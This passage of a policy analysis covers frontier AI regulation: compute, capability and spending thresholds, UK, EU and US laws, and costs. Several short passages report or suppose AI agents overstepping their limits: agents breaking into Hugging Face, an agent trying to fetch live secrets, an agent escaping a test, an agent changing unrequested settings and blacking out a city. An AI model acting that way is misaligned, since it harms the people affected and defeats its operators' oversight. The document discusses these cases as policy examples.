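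The institute's model is the automated vehicles law that Parliament passed in 2024. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers can fill in the details later, but they cannot quietly choose a much lower goal. Frontier AI has no equally natural benchmark, but for biological weapons, an Act might at least require that an AI model give a novice no significant help beyond what public sources already offer.

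Delegation reduces democratic control. MPs can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it, and the House of Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979. A minister who wanted investment from a developer could weaken a test with little public attention. The Act could reduce this risk by requiring ministers to publish AISI's advice before they change a test and to explain any decision to ignore it.

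### When the balance should move towards rules

Schuett and colleagues expect duties to become more specific as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. They would also favour more rules if outsiders became as good as the companies at developing safety measures, or if legal certainty became a main aim of the policy.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Officials began with detailed requirements for power plants, but these proved burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. From the 1990s the regulator relied more on principles. The early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies. Still, the nuclear case is a reason not to assume that regulation naturally ends in detailed rules.

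Some duties can already be written as specific rules. Schuett and colleagues would make reporting duties quite specific, because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. The same reasoning supports fixed deadlines for reporting incidents and a requirement to keep test logs. Rules could also require developers to isolate hacking tests from the internet and stop a test if an agent gets out, because the security practices involved are well understood.

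The standard with stated factors suits the assessment before internal use better than a compulsory test and score, for which the assessment is not ready. The standard should also include one precise rule, that a named executive must sign the assessment before anyone outside the testing team uses the model. The regulator could then prove at least one kind of breach without experts having to argue about it.

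A compulsory test would make sense once independent evaluators got similar results from running it on the same model, and those results reliably predicted how models behaved in real use. The regulator would also need to be able to replace the test within weeks. Even then, the general duty should stay in force, so that a developer that passed the test but knew its model was dangerous would still be breaking the law.

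## Which developers and models should be covered

Lawmakers need to know whom a frontier AI law will cover before they decide how specific to make its duties, because small developers cope less well with vague duties than large ones. They mostly choose among three tests. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and an entity threshold on the company's size, usually measured by revenue or research spending.

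Bommasani and colleagues point out that it matters when each of these measures becomes available. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it. It learns a model's test scores only after training, and its number of users only after release. A law that requires good security during training therefore can't use test scores or user numbers to decide who must comply.

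Outsiders also need a way to check whether a developer is covered. A New York City law on hiring software let employers judge for themselves whether it applied to them. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

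Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

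6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and the same training data would use 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both. The estimate ignores data quality and engineering skill, so two models with the same figure can differ a good deal in ability. It also covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so the developer has to add any later training separately.

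### The figures in force and proposed

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None |
| California, New York and Illinois, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 | None |
| The same three states, large developers | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10^26 | None |
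| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

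The EU's threshold is the most flexible. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below it, using criteria such as test results, the size of the training dataset and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

New York's and California's definitions were originally further apart. New York's RAISE Act first set a $100 million minimum for the cost of training compute and also covered models distilled from larger ones, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. California State Assembly staff recorded that California had raised its own revenue threshold while SB 53 was in the legislature, to address opponents' concerns.

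Anthropic would combine the EU's compute threshold with a test of company size. Its proposal would cover a company that spent $2 billion a year on AI research but trained only models between the two compute thresholds, while the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not. Anthropic had earlier suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It earns far more than either amount, so the higher figure would exempt smaller rivals but still cover Anthropic.

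### Compute as a first filter

The case for compute thresholds took shape when developers were improving models mainly by making them bigger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argued that governments would ideally regulate dangerous capabilities directly but often learn about them only after training or even release. By then someone may have stolen the model. Compute gives an earlier warning. A compute threshold also spares small companies without a separate exemption, because few can afford a very large training run, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes.

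In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed using compute only as an initial filter to identify which models a regulator should examine. The developer's obligations would then depend on other evidence, such as test results. Bommasani and colleagues reached much the same view a year later and advised against using compute alone.

Belfield acknowledged that the argument would weaken if scale stopped driving progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while scale drove progress, regulators could track who was buying chips and energy and roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made both harder because much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each answer.

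Compute thresholds are also becoming less selective. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration adopted that threshold in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company may train dozens of those models and can use the same safety framework for all of them, which makes the increase easier to manage. But a regulator that had to examine 200 models closely would need another criterion to decide where to start.

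### Testing capabilities directly

A capability threshold would address the danger directly. For instance, a law might apply to any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever it cost to train. Anthropic thinks such a threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Maldonado wants Congress to direct a federal testing institute to define frontier models by their capabilities now and keep the definition up to date.

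Developers usually test their own models, so they have a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, regard this incentive as especially harmful because the public depends on developers to find out what their models can do. They add that experts still disagree about which behaviours are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a frontier law should help settle those questions instead of depending on the answers.

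Both points are strong objections to using capability to decide which developers the law covers. They matter less once a developer is covered because of its compute or spending, since the law can then require tests and let outsiders repeat them. At that stage, capability is a reasonable basis for setting how strict the developer's duties are.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target. Their illustrative law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing general-purpose AI, or plans to in the current one. They are not committed to the figure. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.)

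They also argue on practical grounds that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do, and that legislators who know little about machine learning can still follow a company's spending. Compute is harder to count than it looks. Legislators must decide whether to count work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to count computation spent on a technique that failed. States might answer these questions differently, and a company just below the compute threshold would choose the answer that kept it there.

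They also argue that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A spy might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model elsewhere, or an employee might sabotage the systems a developer uses to monitor its agents. Rules about models would not clearly cover either case.

A law that requires a report for each new model has to define what counts as new, because developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new software. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it has found, and also before any decision likely to increase the danger substantially. This duty would apply whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

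Some proponents of regulating AI developers as whole companies compare them with banks. American law often regulates drugs one at a time, because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole institution. A model that a developer hosts and updates every few weeks is like a bank's product, whereas a model with published weights is more like the pill, since the developer's later conduct no longer affects the copies.

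One objection is that a company could avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion by one of a handful of famous developers would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

A more serious objection is that a small company might build something dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI are small by some ordinary measures, such as headcount, while a large company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending would avoid most of the problem with headcount, but it would still miss a small team that found a much cheaper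 method. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They think companies at the frontier would still need their own rules, which is probably right, but those rules would not cover dangerous systems built behind it.

### Hard cases

**A small model distilled from a large one.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens, then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes 6 × 10^23 operations, far below every threshold in the table. But a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so generating the training text took 10^25 operations. If the law counts those operations too, the small model's total is just above the EU's threshold.

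The developer would still count as a frontier developer in California because of its large model, but it would not have to file a separate report on the small one. If a rival had distilled the small model from the large model's answers, the law might not cover the rival at all. A spending test would not reliably cover the rival either, since developers distil mainly to save money. New York's original wording dealt with this case better than the current statute does.

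The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and California's law does much the same. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would become a frontier model partway through the second stage. Counting later training answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism, because they define training compute as what a developer uses before reinforcement learning. They are still right that a given amount of reinforcement learning may add more capability than the same amount of pre-training. Industry observers they cite estimated that everything after pre-training made up 10 to 20% of total training compute in 2025 and expected the share to grow.

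**Extra computation at use.** A model often does better if it can think for longer, or if hundreds of copies work on a problem together. None of the thresholds in the table counts this computation, and adding it would not help much. A model with 200 billion active parameters that wrote a trillion tokens a day for customers would perform 4 × 10^23 operations daily and pass 10^25 in 25 days, so the threshold would measure how popular the model was. It makes more sense to require developers already covered by the law to test their models with as much thinking time, and as many copies, as a determined user could afford.

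Under the FRONTIER Act, the computation counted for a modified model includes what its original developer used. Read literally, this might make a university a frontier developer if it spent $100 fine-tuning an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations, because the lowest tier has no minimum revenue. A court might well avoid that result, but Congress could settle the question by writing an exemption.

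Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, by contrast, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 4 × 10^25. The university would be exempt, but so would a person who removed the model's safeguards, which takes very little computation. Duties on modifiers are probably the wrong way to address that problem. The original developer can test what its model does without safeguards before it publishes the weights, and nobody can do anything as effective afterwards.

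User numbers are useless for deciding whether to cover a model used only inside the company that developed it, and revenue is not much better, because the company may have nothing to sell. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $32 billion that had published almost nothing. An earlier draft of the federal bill used only revenue thresholds and would have left out such a company even if it trained a frontier model. According to the commentary, the new bill fixes this.

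It does so only in part. The two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers in that tier must file a report when they release a model and another if they have a serious incident. A company that released nothing would therefore have to file only incident reports, and would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. Requiring either revenue or spending, as Anthropic's test does, would bring the company into the higher tiers.

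A supermarket chain with $60 billion in revenue could adapt a small model for its website without becoming a frontier developer in California, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute threshold. If it spent $1.5 billion in a year building a general-purpose model that performed poorly, Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would still cover it. In the EU, it could ask the Commission to accept that the model was not advanced enough to pose systemic risk. Covering the supermarket by mistake does little harm, since a safety report would cost a tiny fraction of what it had already spent, but missing a small company with a dangerous model could be much worse.

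### How fast smaller models catch up

A fixed compute threshold is most useful if dangerous capabilities continue to require large amounts of training compute. There is no good measurement of how quickly hacking or biological skills reach models trained with less compute, so the evidence comes from more general abilities. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but o3-mini probably used less than 10^26 operations.

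*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a level of performance that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in a little over two years, though the range allows for about a year and a half to nearly four years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues in 2025, found, however, that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones. Both papers measured how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to when a model trained with little compute could help with a weapon.

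Even the slower estimates imply that a compute threshold needs regular review, but lawmakers first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as computing gets cheaper and more companies cross it, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient. A legislature that wants both will need two thresholds, perhaps a high one that triggers audits and a lower one that requires only a brief notification to the regulator.

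California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recommends allowing reductions, which seems a clear improvement if coverage is meant to depend on danger and not just size. The European Commission can already raise or lower its threshold, or designate a single model without changing the threshold.

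## Whether one government can bind developers based elsewhere, and at what cost

Most of the companies above any threshold Parliament chose would be American. Parliament can write a law that covers them anywhere in the world, but the companies need a reason to obey it.

Lawmakers sometimes fail even to draft rules that cover developers based abroad. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. Baroness Kidron, who proposed the offence, named ChatGPT and Gemini among the chatbots that worried her. But Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, objected that the offence would apply only to companies based in the UK (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*).

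Laws that cover foreign companies are harder to enforce than to write. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million in 2022, and three years later the two were still arguing about whether British law covered the company.

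Britain could enforce rules against frontier developers more easily than against 4chan. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, and all three sell to British customers.

### Five kinds of leverage

A government's most important means of binding a foreign developer is control over access to its market. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, suggested that Britain make transparency "a condition of operating here", in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This works if a developer would lose more by leaving than by disclosing. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer would be much more reluctant to leave the EU.

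How far a government's rules reach depends on the type of duty as well as the size of the market. A developer can satisfy a rule about release in one country by delaying the release there, but a rule about training is hard to confine to one country because the developer trains the same model for everyone. If the EU requires better protection for model weights, customers in Brazil benefit too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". Rules in a small market are less likely to spread this way, because the developer may find it cheaper to leave than to change how it trains.

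A regulator can question a developer's local staff and seize its local property. A company with only a sales office in Britain could close it to escape a fine, but Google DeepMind could not quickly move its London researchers.

A government can also make safety a condition of its own contracts. According to Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, ministers sought powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing some technology contracts. This requirement could keep a risky product out of a government department, but the developer could still sell it to other customers.

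Data centres are a more direct target. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out a new clause for the same bill that would let ministers take power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly called it a "kill switch". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported them in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, but argued that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. Civo would gain from that, but he is right that a shutdown power has limits. It would not reach models running abroad, and closing a British data centre might cut off a hospital whose records are stored there.

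Control of chips could affect training itself. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, most of which American companies design. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest features on these chips, and the Dutch government decides which countries may buy those machines. Many processors use designs from the British company Arm, but Arm has a Japanese owner and most of the chips are made outside Britain.

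| Leverage | Britain | EU | A US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the market | Moderate | Strong | Strong for California, whose economy is larger than Britain's; weaker for small states |
| Offices and staff | Strong over Google DeepMind, moderate over others | Moderate | Very strong for California, where most leading developers are based |
| Public contracts | Moderate | Moderate, but mostly in the hands of national governments | Moderate for large states |
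| Data centres | Strong over computing in Britain, weak over a model that also runs abroad | The same, through national governments | Strong in states with many large data centres |
| Chips | Weak | Potentially strong, through the Dutch government | Almost none |

A US state can set conditions for products from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raised nearly all of those pigs in other states. Companies can still argue that a particular state law burdens trade between states too heavily.

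Britain is itself vulnerable to pressure. In June, an American order cut off foreign customers' access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and no British law could have restored it. On 16 June, four days after the order, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

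### The AI clause in Britain's cyber bill

No frontier AI bill is before Parliament, so the closest Britain has to a law on foreign developers is one clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the cybersecurity rules that twelve regulators enforce for essential services such as energy, water and health, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. It also extends these rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, which must report serious attacks within 24 hours.

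The government did not originally want the bill to single out AI. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative, proposed that incident reports state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way the sector had not seen before. The minister replied that the bill was technology-agnostic and that the government dealt with AI risks mainly at the point of use (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). By July, parliamentarians were complaining of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

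The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as finding out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats. Commentators have criticised the amendment for opposing reasons.

Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a proposed clause would let the British government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. In *Cyber security*, Jack Miller of the security company HelmGuard thinks the clause does too little. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and objects that this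 wording leaves out agents nobody was overseeing in the first place.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a broad power for ministers is different from a duty on companies. Suppose an AI agent at a British electricity company changed settings nobody had asked it to change and blacked out a city. The government might then demand the developer's test results, even if the developer was in San Francisco. But before the blackout, the clause would not have required the developer to test the agent, publish anything or warn the electricity company.

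The phrase "loss of oversight or control" will probably be hard to apply. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks a stranger's computers is an easy case. An agent that a criminal has tricked into stealing files is harder, since its owner has lost control but somebody else has gained it. An agent that nobody ever monitored is harder still. The minister is asking for powers over foreign companies, but Miller reports that when Chi Onwurah asked him for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

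Near misses are another gap. Miller describes an agent at HelmGuard that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Since no incident followed, a company could choose not to disclose such an event. HelmGuard sells protection against this kind of problem, so Miller has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the aviation precedent supports his argument.

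Ministers intend to set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, so developers do not yet know how much they will have to do under the clause. Smith's complaint about scrutiny therefore has some merit, since MPs will have little control over the regulations. She expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs did debate the bill again in late November, but the minister's answer to Onwurah suggests that the debate clarified little.

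### Developers as critical suppliers

The bill can also reach a foreign developer as a supplier. According to a UK government factsheet, regulators will be able to designate "critical suppliers" to essential and digital services, and those suppliers must then meet cybersecurity requirements. Smith argues that a developer could qualify if an energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight model that the company had adapted.

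Smith's claim is plausible for a hosted model but much weaker for a downloaded one. As introduced in November 2025, the bill let a regulator designate a direct supplier to an essential service if an incident affecting the supplier's systems could seriously disrupt that service and harm the economy or daily life. If an electricity company used OpenAI's servers to balance its network, an attack on those servers could have those effects. If the company ran a downloaded model on its own computers, an attack on the developer would not affect that model, and the company might have no contract with the developer.

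Designation would also address only part of the danger. It is meant to keep a supplier's systems secure and running, and a developer could do both well while selling a model that helped people make weapons.

The government also plans to clarify what regulated companies must do about risks from their suppliers. The factsheet mentions contractual requirements, security checks and continuity plans. An electricity company would be responsible for getting suitable terms from its AI supplier, so Britain would not need to enforce anything abroad. But a single water company has little bargaining power with OpenAI, so standard terms agreed by all twelve regulators would help.

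Some peers wanted the bill to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, according to Mondaq. The government rejected a single regulator.

The bill had not become law by early December. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was "enabled using AI tools". After the attack, 10 Downing Street promised another amendment, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The Lords and Commons must agree on the bill's text before it can receive Royal Assent.

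### One American rule or many

California can reach the leading developers more easily than Britain can, but Congress can override California's law. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, and a federal law also displaces any state law that conflicts with it. A president cannot override state law alone unless Congress has given the executive branch that power.

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to block state AI laws without replacing them. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that specifically regulated AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also told officials to look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. The order could not repeal California's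 SB 53, though it could put pressure on the state.

The FRONTIER Act offers states a better deal because it would replace state duties with federal ones. Its sponsors want a ceiling, which is a federal standard that replaces state rules. ARI prefers a floor, which states could add to.

There are good reasons for a federal ceiling on state rules. A developer sells the same model in Chicago and San Francisco, and gains little from describing its tests to two sets of officials. Federal agencies have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help with a nuclear weapon. Without a national law, a few big states make the rules for everyone, and a Texan who dislikes California's choices cannot vote against them.

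Complying with several states' laws is still a small burden for frontier developers, since one safety framework can satisfy California, New York and Illinois. The burden is larger for companies that use AI in hiring or insurance, where state laws vary more. People who complain about a patchwork of AI laws often don't distinguish between the two groups. A federal law for perhaps ten frontier developers would do very little to help a hospital comply with several states' rules on automated decisions.

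State laws have the advantage of already existing, while Congress has not passed a law of its own. States have also tried different rules, and the federal bill's sponsors could borrow the annual audit from a law Illinois had already written. If Congress blocked state laws before its own duties took effect, no developer would have to publish a safety framework in the meantime.

The effect of any preemption clause also depends on its wording. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, appears to rely on older, more general laws. A clause that displaced only state laws written for frontier developers would not affect that suit, but one that covered any state law "relating to" frontier AI safety might end it.

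Federal medical privacy law offers a compromise by setting a national minimum and generally letting states protect patients more strictly. Congress could do the same for frontier AI, or it could bar stricter state rules only on the duties federal law imposes, and only once those duties take effect. The second option would give developers one set of reporting forms while keeping state protections that the federal law did not replace, such as California's for whistleblowers. The question remains open because the FRONTIER Act is still in committee.

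### The Manchester Compact

An international agreement would reach more developers than one government could alone. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who led a Commons debate on AI risks in November, told Nation.Cymru that "AI systems do not respect national borders" (*Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*). The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so rules that all its members enforced would cover almost every frontier developer.

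Burnham calls his proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

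The guardrails on reporting and independent checks are the easiest to turn into law, since Illinois has already passed versions of both. Human control is much harder to legislate, given AISI's doubts about current safety techniques. A government could still promise narrower measures, such as requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model they run.

The Trump administration is the largest obstacle. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain did not sign it either. That September, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Burnham's compact might avoid central control by leaving enforcement to each country,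 but the United States would still have to accept common rules to join.

The White House Accord also calls for outside checks. Trump might accept a voluntary compact on such checks, but it would add little to what the six signatories have already promised. Because the G20 works by consensus, China would also have to agree.

Taxation shows what can happen when the United States refuses to go along with an international agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, and the G20's leaders endorsed it. The agreement let a country collect extra tax from a multinational whose home government did not apply the minimum, so the plan did not depend entirely on American participation. Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States. Five months later, after American threats of retaliatory taxes, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt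 American companies from its main provisions.

Britain could face similar pressure over AI. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology partnership with Britain, reportedly because of wider trade disputes, including one over Britain's digital services tax. But the minimum tax partly succeeded, since Britain and the EU put it into law for many other companies. A compact without the United States could still set common reporting forms and let members share the cost of testing. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and this help could begin before they sign a compact.

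Countries could also exchange warnings now. The package that included the AI amendment would limit international information sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper. Britain could then tell Australia if it learned of another breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal. Japan and South Korea would be excluded, although both have AI laws.

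### What compliance costs

Opponents of regulation often quote large cost figures that are forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The estimate relied partly on a study for the European Commission, but the study's researchers objected that the think tank had exaggerated how many companies would bear the full cost. Their study estimated that a company with no existing quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. Those sums could matter to a start-up selling recruitment software, but they are a poor guide to the costs of frontier developers, whose duties are different.

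Nobody has reliably measured what frontier duties cost developers, but a rough calculation gives the scale. If a developer needed 40 people, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, to write its framework, run the required tests and deal with auditors, it would spend $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.4% for one earning $5 billion. The added cost would probably be smaller, because the leading developers already did much of this work voluntarily.

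Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied about four million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law led about a third of them to leave and roughly halved the number of new ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies shortly after the law took effect, and that Google gained market share from smaller rivals.

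These losses are serious. Some of the apps that left may have been abandoned or careless with personal data, but the fall in new apps also means that some useful products never appeared. However, the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the American frontier laws exempt small developers from their main duties. The findings are therefore a much stronger argument against applying the frontier rules to every developer than against applying them to large ones such as Google.

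### Delayed and withheld products

Smith cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction".

The figures show a real disadvantage, since a British company may be unable to use a model that its American competitor already has. But Britain has no frontier AI law that could explain its 7%. Data protection, online safety rules and ordinary commercial decisions are more likely causes. The EU's extra four percentage points are a better guide to what its own rules add, though they include the effects of its competition law. The percentages also don't distinguish between a model released a week late and one never released.

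Earlier delays fit this explanation. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months later than in Britain and the United States, after answering questions from Ireland's data protection authority. Apple postponed its AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. A strict release rule could still cause new delays, and a duty to submit models to AISI would need a firm deadline for AISI to finish assessing them.

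Nor did light regulation in London secure British access to Fable 5 in June 2026 or to Mythos 5.1 in September.

### Losing ground to China

Opponents also predict that Chinese companies will overtake American or European developers if those developers have to slow down. Nobody has measured this effect, and it depends on the type of rule. Publishing a safety framework takes a developer's lawyers some time but does not interrupt training. A 30-day test before release makes customers wait a month, but the company can train its next model in the meantime, so the delay does not grow with each release. However, if American developers were seven months ahead and paused training for six, they could lose almost all of their lead.

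The argument is therefore quite strong against a long pause by one country but weak against disclosure or incident reporting. China regulates its own developers too, and the EU's law covers Chinese companies that sell there. Some requirements would even protect the American lead. A rival that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model, so a rule that makes theft harder helps the company that has to follow it.

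### Whether safeguards raise adoption

The House of Commons business committee argues that safeguards would lead more businesses to use AI. Surveys give this some support. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But people who say they would feel more comfortable may not behave differently, and a finance director may care more about price.

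Evidence from American hospitals is mixed. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in 2009 that state medical privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by about 24%, partly because the laws made it harder to exchange records with other hospitals. A 2016 study by Idris Adjerid and colleagues found that privacy rules alone tended to hold back networks for sharing patients' records, but that more of these networks developed in states that combined financial incentives with a requirement for patients' consent.

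Frontier AI laws could differ from both cases because they put duties on the developer and don't restrict how the hospital uses the model. A hospital might be more willing to buy a model if an independent auditor had checked the developer's claims. Researchers could begin to test this after Illinois's audits start in 2028, by studying whether the published reports influenced what hospitals and other customers bought.
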